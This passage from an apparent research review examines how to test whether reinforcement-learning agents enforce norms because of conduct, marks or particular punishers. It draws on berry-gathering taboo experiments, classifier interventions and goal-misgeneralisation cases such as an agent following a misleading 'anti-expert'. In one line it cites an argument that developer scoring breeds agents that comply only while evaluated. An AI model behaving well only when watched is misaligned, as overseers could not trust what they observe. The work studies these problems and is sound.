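Suppose the tester runs the four combinations of conduct and mark without the sanctioner and finds these zap rates, which are invented:

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Compliant | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The conduct effect is the average change in the zap rate when the target is violating instead of compliant. There are two such changes, one for marked targets and one for unmarked targets:

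Conduct effect = ½ [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.25 − 0.05)] = ½ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15

The mark effect compares marked with unmarked targets in the same way, once for violating and once for compliant targets:

Mark effect = ½ [(0.90 − 0.25) + (0.80 − 0.05)] = ½ (0.65 + 0.75) = 0.70

The interaction measures how much the effect of conduct depends on the mark. It is the conduct effect among marked targets minus the conduct effect among unmarked targets:

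Interaction = (0.90 − 0.80) − (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10

This agent responds mostly to the mark, but it also responds to conduct, zapping unmarked violators five times as often as unmarked compliant agents. The negative interaction means that conduct makes less difference when a mark is present. This could be an artefact of the scale, since a zap rate that is already 0.80 has little room to rise. Odds, the number of zaps per non-zap, have no such ceiling. Violating multiplies the odds of a zap by about 6.3 for unmarked targets and by 2.25 for marked ones, so conduct matters less for marked targets on this scale too.

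If the tester had used only the two conflicting combinations, the agent's zap rates would have been 0.80 for marked compliant targets and 0.25 for unmarked violators. These rates show that the agent usually follows the mark when the two cues conflict. But the tester also needs the rate when neither cue is present, 0.05, to recognise the 0.25 as a response to conduct. Reducing the two effects to a ratio would lose still more information. The mark accounts for 82 per cent of the two effects combined, but the same would be true of an agent with effects of 0.07 and 0.015, which hardly responds to either cue.

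The example also shows that training scores can differ little between an agent that responds mainly to the mark and one that responds mainly to conduct. Suppose that mark and conduct agree in 98 per cent of encounters, split evenly between marked violators and unmarked compliant agents, with 1 per cent for each kind of conflict. The agent above then acts correctly in 91.1 per cent of encounters. An agent with the two middle rates exchanged would zap unmarked violators at 0.80 and marked compliant agents at 0.25, giving a conduct effect of 0.70 and a mark effect of 0.15. It would act correctly in 92.2 per cent of encounters, about one percentage point more.

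### Why one population is one piece of evidence

Even if the tester repeats the trials thousands of times, they all measure the result of one training run, and another run of the same program may turn out differently. The populations that Vinitsky and colleagues trained settled on different crops, and some chose blue, which none of the agents preferred. Whether a population comes to rely on marks may also depend on chance, for example if early zaps happen to hit agents that others have just zapped.

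An experiment should compare populations rather than individual agents. The sixteen agents in a population are not independent cases, because they trained together and learned from the same public record of sanctions. Köster and colleagues exposed each population to only one of three sets of rules.

Suppose the mark effect averages 0.70 across populations, with a standard deviation of 0.20, another invented figure. With 100 trials of each combination at the rates above, the tester can measure one population's mark effect with a standard error of about 0.035, but the next population's effect may easily differ by 0.20 or more. Averaging over ten populations gives a standard error of 0.064. Running a hundred times as many trials on the same ten would reduce this only to 0.063, while training forty populations, with the original 100 trials per combination, would halve it to 0.032.

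Each population also needs its own definition of a violation. In one that has settled on blue, planting red is the violation. Before running the trials, the tester therefore has to establish whom each population punishes, and should decide how to treat populations with no clear norm. Deciding this after seeing the results would make it easy to keep only the populations that support a favoured hypothesis.

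### Three readouts in a CNM agent

For most agents, the tester can observe only behaviour. A CNM agent provides more evidence because its classifier is separate from its policy. The tester can read the classifier's output, Ψ, and record what the policy does when it receives the verdict, 1 for a zap or 0 for none. The tester can also flip the verdict and run the policy again with everything else unchanged.

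Suppose two agents both zap marked compliant targets at a rate of 0.80. In the first agent, Ψ is 0.85, so the verdict is 1, and when the tester flips it to 0, the zap rate falls to 0.10. This agent's classifier has learned to respond to the mark, and its policy follows the classifier. In the second agent, Ψ is 0.10, so the verdict is already 0, and flipping it to 1 raises the zap rate only to 0.82. This agent's classifier is right about the target, but its policy responds to the mark in its own view of the scene and depends little on the verdict. A better classifier would therefore correct the first agent's mistake but barely change the second's.

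A tester who sees the second pattern should also look for another motive, such as a rival's berries, because the agent loses pseudoreward when it zaps against the verdict.

Two parts of one agent can learn different things from the same experience, as Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. Their agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

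For all three readouts, a target with an altered mark or colour has to appear in both the current frame and the previous one, because the classifier works one frame behind the policy. The tester can also use this delay to show the mark to only one of the two networks, which is another way to find out which network it acts through.

Researchers have used similar interventions on other agents with readable internal variables. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing program that assigns each position to a learned concept before it chooses a move. When the researchers replaced the concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions, the move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 cases. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents agents whose concepts a human expert can correct while the agents run. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023)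 reports that such interventions can show whether a team has learned to coordinate and which information about other agents it uses to do so.

A tester who flips a CNM agent's verdict should check that a 1 produces more zaps and a 0 produces fewer. If both flips merely make the agent erratic, they show little more than that it is sensitive to disturbance. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its agents won every episode of a combat game until the researchers fixed one of their internal concepts at 0 or 1. For the three concepts listed, the win rate fell to between 0 and 0.10 with the concept at 0, and to between 0.30 and 0.70 with it at 1, over ten episodes each. The policy clearly depended on these concepts, but because both settings lowered the win rate, part of the drop may have come from holding a changing signal constant.

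### Unfamiliar combinations

The policy may respond arbitrarily to a flipped verdict because it has rarely received a 1 along with a view of an innocent target. The same objection applies to the whole test. Marked compliant agents are rare in training when mark and conduct nearly always agree, and they never occur in some environments, such as the one Li and colleagues built, where no compliant agent carries the red X. A neural network produces an output for any image, even one unlike all its training images. If that output is arbitrary, a zap rate of 0.80 for marked compliant targets is an accident, and the tester can't infer from it what the agent learned.

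*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence against treating such behaviour as arbitrary. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then tested the agents in new mazes on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

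Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object was chosen more often in each of the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. If the agents had chosen arbitrarily, the predictions would have been no better than guessing, which is right about half the time.

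Consistent behaviour can still come from features that a network happens to find easy to learn. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose colour over shape when offered a yellow gem and a red line, going to the gem 89 per cent of the time. A large mark effect may likewise arise partly because a bright, simple mark is easier to detect than planting. The effect is real and may well predict how the agent will behave, but a fainter mark could give a different result. The tester should therefore follow Kim and colleagues' advice to balance the cues, first checking how reliably the agent's networks can distinguish each cue when the other is absent.

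The tester should also check that the agent is still competent. Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed, undirected policy. In a small grid world, their method put the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal above 0.99 when it walked efficiently to the wrong place, and at about 0.07 when it got stuck. A simpler check would do for the berry game. If the agent still turns towards targets, fires within range and gathers berries normally, the strange target has not just confused it. The tester should record all the agent's actions, because an agent that runs away from a marked target has the same zap rate as one that ignores it.

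To test whether the agent is reacting only to a strange appearance, the tester can give compliant targets a neutral new mark, such as a purple stripe that never appeared in training and is about as large and bright as the sanction mark. If the agent zaps plain compliant targets at a rate of 0.05, those with the stripe at 0.15, and those with the sanction mark at 0.80, then strangeness accounts for about 0.10 of the increase and the remaining 0.65 depends on the sanction mark itself. If the stripe had instead raised the rate to 0.75, the agent would seem to zap anything unusual, and it would be wrong to conclude that it had learned to follow sanctions.

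The stripe does not control for unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as a red planter with a sanction mark. The tester can control for these with graded conflicts, which move in small steps from ordinary cases towards the full conflict. The mark can go from faint to full strength, or the target can plant four red berries and one blue, then three red and two blue, and so on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar with a simulated mouse that had mostly found its cheese in the corner of a maze during training. They tested it on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places, and mapped where it found the cheese. With better training methods, or more conflict cases in training, it succeeded over a larger area.

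If an agent's zap rate rises steadily as the mark becomes clearer, the agent is less likely to be responding arbitrarily to the final step. A sudden jump is harder to interpret in a CNM agent, because the verdict switches from 0 to 1 when Ψ reaches 0.5. The tester should therefore examine Ψ, which can rise smoothly even when the agent's behaviour changes abruptly.

A third remedy is to include a few conflict cases in training, so that they are no longer new to the agent. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents' performance by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The share of conflict cases needed varies between tasks. With standard training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues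 needed conflicts in about 1 per cent of levels when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, and in about 10 per cent when it was the corner of the maze. An agent that meets conflicts between mark and conduct in 2 per cent of encounters could therefore learn to respond to either one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose training levels by the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select such levels more often. With these methods, conflicts in 1 per cent of the original corner-maze levels were enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. If the original levels contained no conflicts, only methods that could also edit levels were able to create some.

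In vision research, Geirhos and colleagues went further and trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the answer. The share of answers that matched shape rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The same kind of network could therefore learn to use shape when trained on such pictures.

However, training on conflict cases produces a different agent, so it can't reveal what the original one had learned. It is most useful for comparing two sets of populations, one trained with marks on some innocent agents and the other without. The designers should add only marks, not extra zaps, because false zaps in the public record could change the norm itself. If the conduct effect is large in the first set and small in the second, the agents could recognise the forbidden planting all along, and relied on the mark because their training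 gave them little reason not to. If the effect is small in both, either there were too few conflicts or the agents could not recognise the conduct, and the designers would have to raise the share of conflicts to find out which.

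## Agents shown a violation mark without a violation

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to running one part of such a test in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They showed frozen agents a player that carried a violation mark although it had done nothing wrong, and agents trained under a taboo zapped it. The study is the published version of their 2020 preprint on silly rules, and it adds the tests on frozen agents while keeping the same environment and rewards.

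### The poisonous berry

Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries for 1,000 steps on a 33-by-12 grid. Each agent has its own neural network and learns only from its own experience. The berries come in 24 colours and are normally worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one caused the loss. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

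Berries regrow so quickly that the agents barely compete for them. This removes a motive that complicates the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, where an agent may zap a rival to get its fruit.

A taboo can help with the delay, because punishment may come long before the poison takes effect. When the punishing beam hits a target, the target loses 35 points. The shooter gains 15 points if the target carries the violation mark and loses 20 if it does not.

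Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions:

- No rules (5 populations): no berry is forbidden, no agent is ever marked, and punishing always loses points.
- Important rule (15 populations): the poisonous berry is forbidden.
- Silly rule (15 populations): the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both forbidden.

These payoffs largely determine what an agent should learn. If a target has probability q of carrying the mark, hitting it earns 35q − 20 points on average, which is positive only when q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Firing at random therefore loses points, while hitting a marked agent earns almost as much as eating four berries. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points but risks a loss of 35. Even if the berry is harmless, eating it loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The real threshold is lower,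 because the agent can usually eat a permitted berry nearby instead.

### What the populations learned

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. With either set of taboos, time spent poisoned soon dropped below the level of the populations without rules. After the early learning, collective return was also higher with a taboo, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. These losses are considerable, at 20 points for the group each time an agent punishes a marked player and 55 each time it punishes an unmarked one.

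The agents first stopped shooting unmarked players, then became better at shooting marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Köster and colleagues conclude that compliance depends on enforcement, because an agent has little reason to avoid a forbidden berry until others punish reliably.

At first, populations with the silly rule, which had two forbidden types of berry, ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than populations with a single taboo. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total and spent less time poisoned. They also had higher collective returns, but only temporarily. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the difference was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and remained so in the fourth and fifth after correction for ten comparisons. The preprint suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless rule may have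 offset the benefit, or that agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly.

If practice in punishing leads to compliance, populations that punish more early in training should be poisoned less later. Köster and colleagues compared the number of punishments in the first 200 million steps with the time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. The correlation was −0.79 under the important rule (p = 0.0004) and −0.39 under the silly rule (p = 0.15), with 15 populations in each. The second result could be due to chance. However, nearly all the silly-rule populations punished often and were seldom poisoned later, and this smaller variation makes a correlation harder to detect.

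In these groups, every agent's behaviour affected every other's. An agent might have eaten less poison because it recognised the pink berry, or because it spent its time chasing marked players. The researchers tested agents alone to tell such explanations apart.

### One object in an empty room

For these probes, Köster and colleagues saved each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training. They put the agent in a small, empty room with one object in front of it and let it act without learning. The object was either a marked player or one of six berries: the poisonous one, the harmless one that the silly rule forbids, and four that no condition forbids. A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or zapped the player, or after 30 steps. The researchers took a shorter time to mean a stronger tendency to eat or zap.

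The researchers repeated each trial 20 times and averaged the results over the 12 agents in a population, so each population counted as one data point. The average does not show how individual trials went, since a mean of 15 steps could come from agents that always waited 15 steps or from agents that acted at once in half the trials and never in the rest.

Agents trained without rules did not learn to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents trained under either set of taboos did, and the silly-rule agents avoided it more strongly. The silly-rule agents also learned to avoid the harmless forbidden berry. They zapped the marked player more readily than agents trained under the important rule alone.

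The researchers repeated their earlier comparison using the probe data. Populations that zapped the marked player more readily in the first 200 million steps were less inclined to eat the poisonous berry in the next 200 million. The correlation was −0.86 under the important rule (p < 0.0001) and −0.46 under the silly rule (p = 0.085).

Köster and colleagues present the probes as an answer to the problem that agents in a group influence one another, but the probes solve it only partly. Testing an agent alone removes the influence of others during the test but not during training. And a population whose networks happened to learn quickly could become good at both zapping and avoiding poison without the first skill causing the second.

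The comparison between conditions is better evidence of a causal effect because the researchers chose which populations had the silly rule. Those populations punished more early on and ate less poison later. But the silly rule might have helped in some way other than giving agents practice in punishing. For example, being punished for eating a second kind of berry may have taught agents sooner that a berry's colour matters.

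### Why enforcement follows the mark

The marked player in the probe had eaten nothing, and the room contained no berries. Agents still zapped the player, so they did not need to see a violation to punish.

This result is expected under the reward scheme, because the mark alone determines whether a shot earns a reward. An agent could not identify offenders any sooner by watching what others eat, because the mark appears as soon as the offender eats the berry.

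The mark is also much easier to detect than the offence. Each object takes up a single pixel in the agents' view, so a marked player appears as a pixel of a different colour. To recognise a violation, an agent would have to compare successive images and notice that a player had moved onto a pink pixel.

Training includes cases where the mark and past conduct don't match. After a punishment, the offender loses its mark, although it has eaten the forbidden berry. An agent that remembered the offence and fired again would lose 20 points. Agents therefore learn from the rewards to follow the mark and disregard the target's history.

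Both taboos produce the same mark, so an agent that has learned to punish violations of one can punish violations of the other without further learning. Köster and colleagues call enforcement a transferable skill because much of it consists of actions directed at the offender, such as chasing it. They conjecture that if the program also marked agents that failed to punish, other agents would learn to punish them too.

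The experiments did not test transfer by changing the taboo. A researcher could do this by forbidding a different berry late in training. If enforcement depends only on the mark, agents should immediately punish others for eating the new berry, but should need further punishments to learn to avoid it themselves. The evidence so far is that agents learn to punish faster when a second taboo, on a harmless berry, gives them more marked targets to practise on. This requires little generalisation, because both taboos produce the same mark. Faster learning would have been stronger evidence of a general skill if the harmless berry had produced a mark of a different colour.

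The probe doesn't show whether the agents know which act the mark stands for. In training, every marked player had eaten a forbidden berry. Because an agent sees only 15 by 15 cells, it must often have met marked players without having seen their violations. An agent that knew the taboo could therefore reasonably take the mark as evidence of a violation elsewhere. It would zap the marked player in the empty room, and so would an agent that knew nothing about berries.

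In terms of the previous section's factorial design, the probe therefore omits information about conduct but doesn't make it conflict with the mark. A conflict would require the target to eat a permitted berry in full view of the tested agent and then become marked.

The result also has limited bearing on agents that must work out a norm for themselves. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the classification of berries and the reward for punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues call this classification "hand-crafted", unlike the one their own agents learn from public sanctions. The berry world rewards agents for shooting marked players, and they learn to do so. A CNM agent gets no such reward from its environment, so if it came to rely on a mark, the cause would have to be the group's sanctions or its own learning.

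### Why compliance follows the berry

An agent never sees its own mark, so it cannot use the mark to decide what to eat. It can see the berry's colour before eating, so it has to learn to avoid that colour.

In the probes, agents trained under a taboo avoided the forbidden berry even though the room contained no punisher and no marked player. An agent that avoided the berry only near marked players, or only near a particular punisher, would have eaten it. For compliance, this evidence favours the conduct hypothesis over the cue and sanctioner hypotheses.

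The harmless forbidden berry is the clearest evidence, because punishment is the only reason to avoid it. Agents might have avoided the pink berry partly because of its poison, although the poison alone did not teach the populations without rules to avoid it.

An agent that avoids a forbidden berry in an empty room may still care about punishment. A mark remains until somebody punishes its bearer, so an agent that eats the berry in private may still lose 35 points when it next meets another agent. An agent concerned only with its own score would therefore have good reason to comply even when alone. The researchers would have had to repeat the berry probes with another player in view to find out whether company makes a difference.

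An agent has to learn compliance separately for each rule. If it knows that pink berries lead to punishment, it cannot infer whether green ones do, because no pattern connects the colours. However, each rule is easier to learn when the group punishes quickly and reliably, since the loss then comes soon after the agent eats the berry. Köster and colleagues explain the benefit of the silly rule this way: violations of it help the group become better at punishing, and better punishment helps each agent learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

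### The violator without a mark

Showing enforcers a player that has visibly eaten a forbidden berry but carries no mark would test more directly what they know. Köster and colleagues did not run this trial. Their methods list the seven objects they used in the probes, and the only player among them is marked. The article doesn't mention a supplement with further probes, and the 2020 preprint doesn't contain any.

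They also did not test an unmarked player that had done nothing, so the probe alone can't show that agents responded to the mark. The agents might have zapped any player they found in an empty room. The training data make this unlikely in general, since agents soon learned to zap far fewer unmarked players.

But that improvement did not always last. Köster and colleagues report in the preprint that some populations with only the important rule went back to frequently punishing unmarked players, while no population with the silly rule did. They leave the cause open and note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. The relapses may occur because marked players become rare once most agents comply, so agents get less practice telling them apart from unmarked ones. An agent saved during a relapse might zap the marked player as readily as a discriminating agent would, and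 only a trial with an unmarked player would show the difference.

The researchers could create an unmarked violator by switching off the marking and letting another player eat a pink berry in front of the tested agent. Judging by the rewards, the agent will not fire, because it has always lost points for shooting unmarked players. This outcome would confirm that the mark is necessary for punishment, but not that the agent is unaware of the violation. The agent may recognise the violation and hold its fire because it has learned that it would lose points.

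There is some reason to think the agent could recognise a violation. Besides learning from rewards, the agents trained on a second task, contrastive predictive coding, which teaches a network to represent information that helps predict what it will observe next. Since players change colour when they eat a forbidden berry, a network could improve its predictions by learning which berries have this effect. A researcher could test for this by checking whether the network's internal activity changes when another player eats a pink berry, before any mark appears. If it did, the agent would have information about the offence that did not show in its punishing.

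### What a silly rule separates

A silly rule leads agents to punish a harmless act, so it separates punishment from harm, but not from wrongdoing. In the silly-rule condition, eating the harmless berry is a violation because the group's rules forbid it. Every agent that eats it becomes marked, and only agents that have eaten a forbidden berry become marked. The mark therefore matches conduct as closely as it does under the important rule, so adding silly rules doesn't show whether an enforcer responds to the conduct or to the mark.

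Studies define "silly" rules slightly differently. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, which introduced the term, calls a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, and silly if it does not. Strictly applied, this definition would make even the taboo on poison silly, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. Köster and colleagues instead call a rule silly if it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, including that of the agent that follows it.

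Separating punishment from harm helps explain compliance. Agents kept eating the poisonous berry when nobody punished them for it, and avoided a harmless one when others punished them for eating it. Their avoidance therefore depended on punishment, not on whether the berry was harmful. Silly rules are useful in tests of language models for a related reason. Li et al. and Wynn et al. use arbitrary norms so that a model can't succeed by recalling a rule it already knows.

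How much a silly rule helps depends on the environment. In the preprint, Köster and colleagues varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison took effect from 50 to 150 steps. They measured the difference in collective return between the silly-rule and important-rule populations in the middle of training. The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more berry types and longer delays. This fits their explanation, because these changes give agents more opportunities to punish or make it harder for them to identify the poison on their own. But the benefit did not rise steadily with any of the three, and it was greatest with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

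*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* reports a different benefit of silly rules, which is that they give agents more chances to learn how many members of the group are willing to punish. The agents in its simulations know all the rules from the start but not how many punishers there are, and they leave if they expect too little protection. When punishers lost little by maintaining silly rules, groups with many of these rules were better at surviving periods when agents wrongly believed enforcement was weak, and broke up sooner when it really had become too weak. But when punishers lost 0.02 points per interaction, compared with the 1 point at stake for a victim under an important rule, groups with a high proportion of silly rules collapsed quickly.

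## Agents whose sanctioners are removed, replaced or biased

Köster and colleagues' agents avoided a forbidden berry even when alone in a room, so their compliance did not depend on having a punisher in view. But every agent in that world earned the same points for punishing the same offences, so agents had little to gain from telling punishers apart. The sanctioner hypothesis is more plausible in groups where only some members punish, or where different members punish different things. Researchers can test it in such groups by removing the sanctioner, replacing it, or leaving it in place without the power to punish.

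### Removing, replacing and disarming a sanctioner

Suppose a population in Allelopathic Harvest grows red berries and zaps agents that plant green. One member, the punisher, looks distinctive and delivers most of the zaps. The tested agent prefers green berries, so it has a reason to plant green whenever it won't be zapped. If it plants only red while the punisher is near, it could be avoiding green everywhere, wherever some agent might zap it, or only near this punisher.

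| Situation | Avoids green everywhere | Avoids green near any possible punisher | Avoids green near the familiar punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other agent in view | Plants red | Plants green | Plants green |
| Armed stranger instead of the familiar punisher | Plants red | Plants red | Plants green |
| Familiar punisher disarmed, at first | Plants red | Plants red | Plants red |
| Familiar punisher disarmed, after the agent has had time to learn this | Plants red | Plants green | Plants green |

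Removing every punisher shows whether the agent needs one present, but not whether it needs a particular one. The tester has to bring in a stranger who is able to punish to find that out.

An agent may also comply in private because others could punish it later for having turned green. The berry world of Köster and colleagues has a similar problem. The designers could rule this out by making the colour fade within a few steps during training, so that planting green in private carries no later risk.

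The tester can also keep the punisher's appearance and change what it punishes, so that it now zaps agents for planting red. The tested agent's network is frozen, but a CNM agent's policy carries memory within an episode, so a few unexpected zaps could still change its behaviour. If the agent keeps planting red, either it is following the group's rule or its memory does not let it adapt. If it switches to green, it may be deferring to this punisher or just reacting to being hit. A second set of trials, in which an ordinary agent delivers the same zaps, would separate deference from a reaction to being hit. The familiar punisher's identity matters only if its zaps change the agent's planting more than the ordinary agent's do.

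Disarming a punisher can mean that its beam doesn't fire at all, or that it fires and leaves its usual mark but does the target no harm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) point out in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* that a sanction provides both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. Stopping the beam removes both, while making it harmless removes only the motive. People may respond to the evidence alone. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones.

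If a CNM population kept learning after zaps became harmless, its agents would still have reason to zap green planters, because neither the classifier nor the pseudoreward depends on how much a zap harms its target. But the agents complied because being zapped lost them time and points, so their compliance should fade.

An agent's avoidance of green might fade slowly, because an agent that never plants green cannot learn from experience that doing so has become safe. If it plants green once in 1,000 opportunities, it needs about 20,000 opportunities to experience 20 harmless violations. Seeing others go unpunished would help only indirectly, since the public record trains the classifier and not the policy.

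Developers who score an agent's behaviour in training are its sanctioners too. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that this kind of training selects for agents that comply only while someone is evaluating them.

### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge make disarming part of their definition of a norm. They propose three tests, which a researcher can run on any group of agents without knowing how the agents work inside:

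- Regularity: does variation in some behaviour, such as which berry agents plant, shrink across the population?
- Social maintenance: does the regularity disappear when the researcher removes the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes? A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about.
- Multiple equilibria: does the group settle on different behaviour when the researcher runs it many times under similar conditions?

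The test for multiple equilibria excludes cases where social pressure always leads to the same outcome, which Anagnou and Salge call social scaffolding. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react to price changes first. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. No firm would have paid for this without rivals, so the pressure is social. But firms in every such market push towards the highest speed that technology allows, and no market settles on a slower one.

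The populations of Vinitsky and colleagues do well on two of the tests, because many of them moved towards a single crop and different runs settled on different crops. Nobody appears to have tested them for social maintenance by switching off the beams after a crop had become established. The comparison populations cannot replace that test, because they lacked the classifier but still had beams. The taboos of Köster and colleagues would probably fail the test for multiple equilibria, because the program decides which berries are forbidden, so repeated runs under the same rules can only lead to the same taboo.

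A regularity that persists after sanctions are disabled may still be a norm. Anagnou and Salge count it as an internalised norm if members of the same community enforced it in the past, even though nobody maintains it any longer. If they never enforced it, the environment may be producing it, as with the animals at the water hole. It may also be what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity, which a language model has picked up from text about communities that did enforce it.

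With artificial agents, researchers can usually find out whether punishment originally taught the agents to comply by checking the training logs, or by training a second population in which nobody can punish. To test whether compliance still depends on punishment, they need to remove the sanctioners while the agents are still learning, since agents that have stopped learning would comply either way. They can then measure how fast compliance declines as the agents discover that violations go unpunished.

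The test for social maintenance tests the group rather than what each member has learned. If a city disconnected every car horn and drivers began cutting into exit queues, they might still know that other drivers condemned cutting in.

### Guides and chieftains that mislead

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes the closest experiment to replacing a sanctioner, which involved a guide. A reinforcement-learning agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and sometimes disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

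The researchers then replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than random moves would have. It could still find its way around obstacles, whereas it got stuck when the researchers instead turned its view upside down. The agent could also observe its own recent rewards, so it had enough information to discover that the anti-expert was misleading it. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, because following the expert had worked as well in training as learning the order.

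*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) reports that its agent repeated a partner's route after the partner had left, even when the route was wrong. In a removal test, behaviour that continues without its source may therefore look as if the agent has learned what is right, when it has only memorised what the source did. The researchers could not tell whether the agent remembered a path or an order of spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves, so that the two kinds of memory would lead the agent to different places.

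They attribute the failure to training the agent only with near-perfect experts, and propose using a wider range of partners. The equivalent for sanctions would be to train agents among punishers of varying reliability, so that an agent benefits from checking which punishers to believe.

In later work by Wynn and colleagues, language-model agents kept copying their companions' unenforced habits even when the researchers penalised the copying. Components designed to attend to sanctions reduced the copying but did not end it.

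An institution may announce a rule that nobody enforces, rather than demonstrating what to do as a guide does. In *Normative Modules*, the chieftain of a farming village tells everyone to harvest apples, but the other villagers harvest a different fruit and criticise anyone who obeys the chieftain. The researchers program these villagers to behave this way and add one newcomer, an agent based on GPT-4 that is told to "be a good citizen".

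A newcomer without a normative module often kept picking apples despite the criticism. A newcomer with the module predicted whether the community would criticise each action it considered, and whether the chieftain would. It decided how much weight to give the chieftain's judgment using the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which lowers an adviser's weight when its predictions prove wrong. This newcomer still picked apples when only one villager could criticise it, but almost stopped when there were five.

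In a second experiment, several chieftains gave different instructions and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module obeyed the same chieftain at least 90 per cent of the time in every version, while the plain newcomer often did not, especially in small villages. The researchers ran each version only three times.

These results show that the module helped the newcomer disregard an announcement, but not that the newcomer learned from sanctions. The villagers always harvested the fruit that they did not criticise others for picking, so a newcomer that copied the majority and ignored all criticism would have done equally well. To distinguish learning from sanctions from copying, the experiment would need villagers who criticise others for picking the same fruit they harvest themselves.

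The altar in Trivedi et al. could support a similar test, but so far the colour it displays has always matched the rewards for punishing. Trivedi et al. leave unreliable and conflicting institutions to future work.

### Learners that ask why a sanction was given

An agent could cope better with a changed sanctioner if it treated each sanction as evidence that needs explaining. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built learners that reason this way about ordinary behaviour. Each learner considers 68 possible norms and assigns a probability to each. When it sees another agent act, it asks how likely that action would be if a given norm were in force, and updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule:

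P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

For example, an agent that wants apples but walks around a neighbour's well-stocked orchard is doing something unlikely, unless a norm forbids taking apples from another's territory. The detour therefore raises the probability of that norm. The learner complies because its designers gave it an internal cost for violations. For a single norm, its reward from a violation is

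ordinary reward − P(norm) × cost of violation

Belief and motivation are separate terms here, so a researcher could change one without the other. The experiments contain no sanctions, which makes these agents an extreme case of compliance without a sanctioner. Prohibitions survived even when novices had replaced every original member and lifespans were as short as 50 steps. Obligations, such as cleaning a dirty river, did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps.

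Without sanctions, the learners also inferred norms that did not exist. In groups that practised five norms, a learner had identified 83 per cent of them after 300 steps, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. One learner concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. It had never seen anyone move then, because other agents kept the river cleaner than that. Learners also tended to doubt a real obligation for farmers to pay cleaners, because farmers had trouble catching up with the cleaners to pay them. Sanctions could correct both errors, since a group would punish a farmer who failed to pay but would have no reason to punish an agent for moving when the river was dirty.

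This works only if the learner can trust the sanctioner. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, argue that observers of a punishment judge the act and the punisher together. In their model, an authority chooses a response p, which can be no punishment, a mild one or a harsh one, according to its total utility:

U(p) = α₀ α_justice U_justice(p) + α_target U_target(p)

U_justice is highest when the harm of the punishment matches the wrongness of the act, and falls when the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. U_target becomes more negative as the target suffers more. The α values are weights (α₀ is a constant). An authority with a large α_justice adjusts its punishments to the offence, while one with a strongly negative α_target tends to punish harshly whatever the target did. The authority usually, but not always, chooses the response with the highest utility.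 An observer who sees the choice works backwards to the combinations of wrongness and motives that make it likely.

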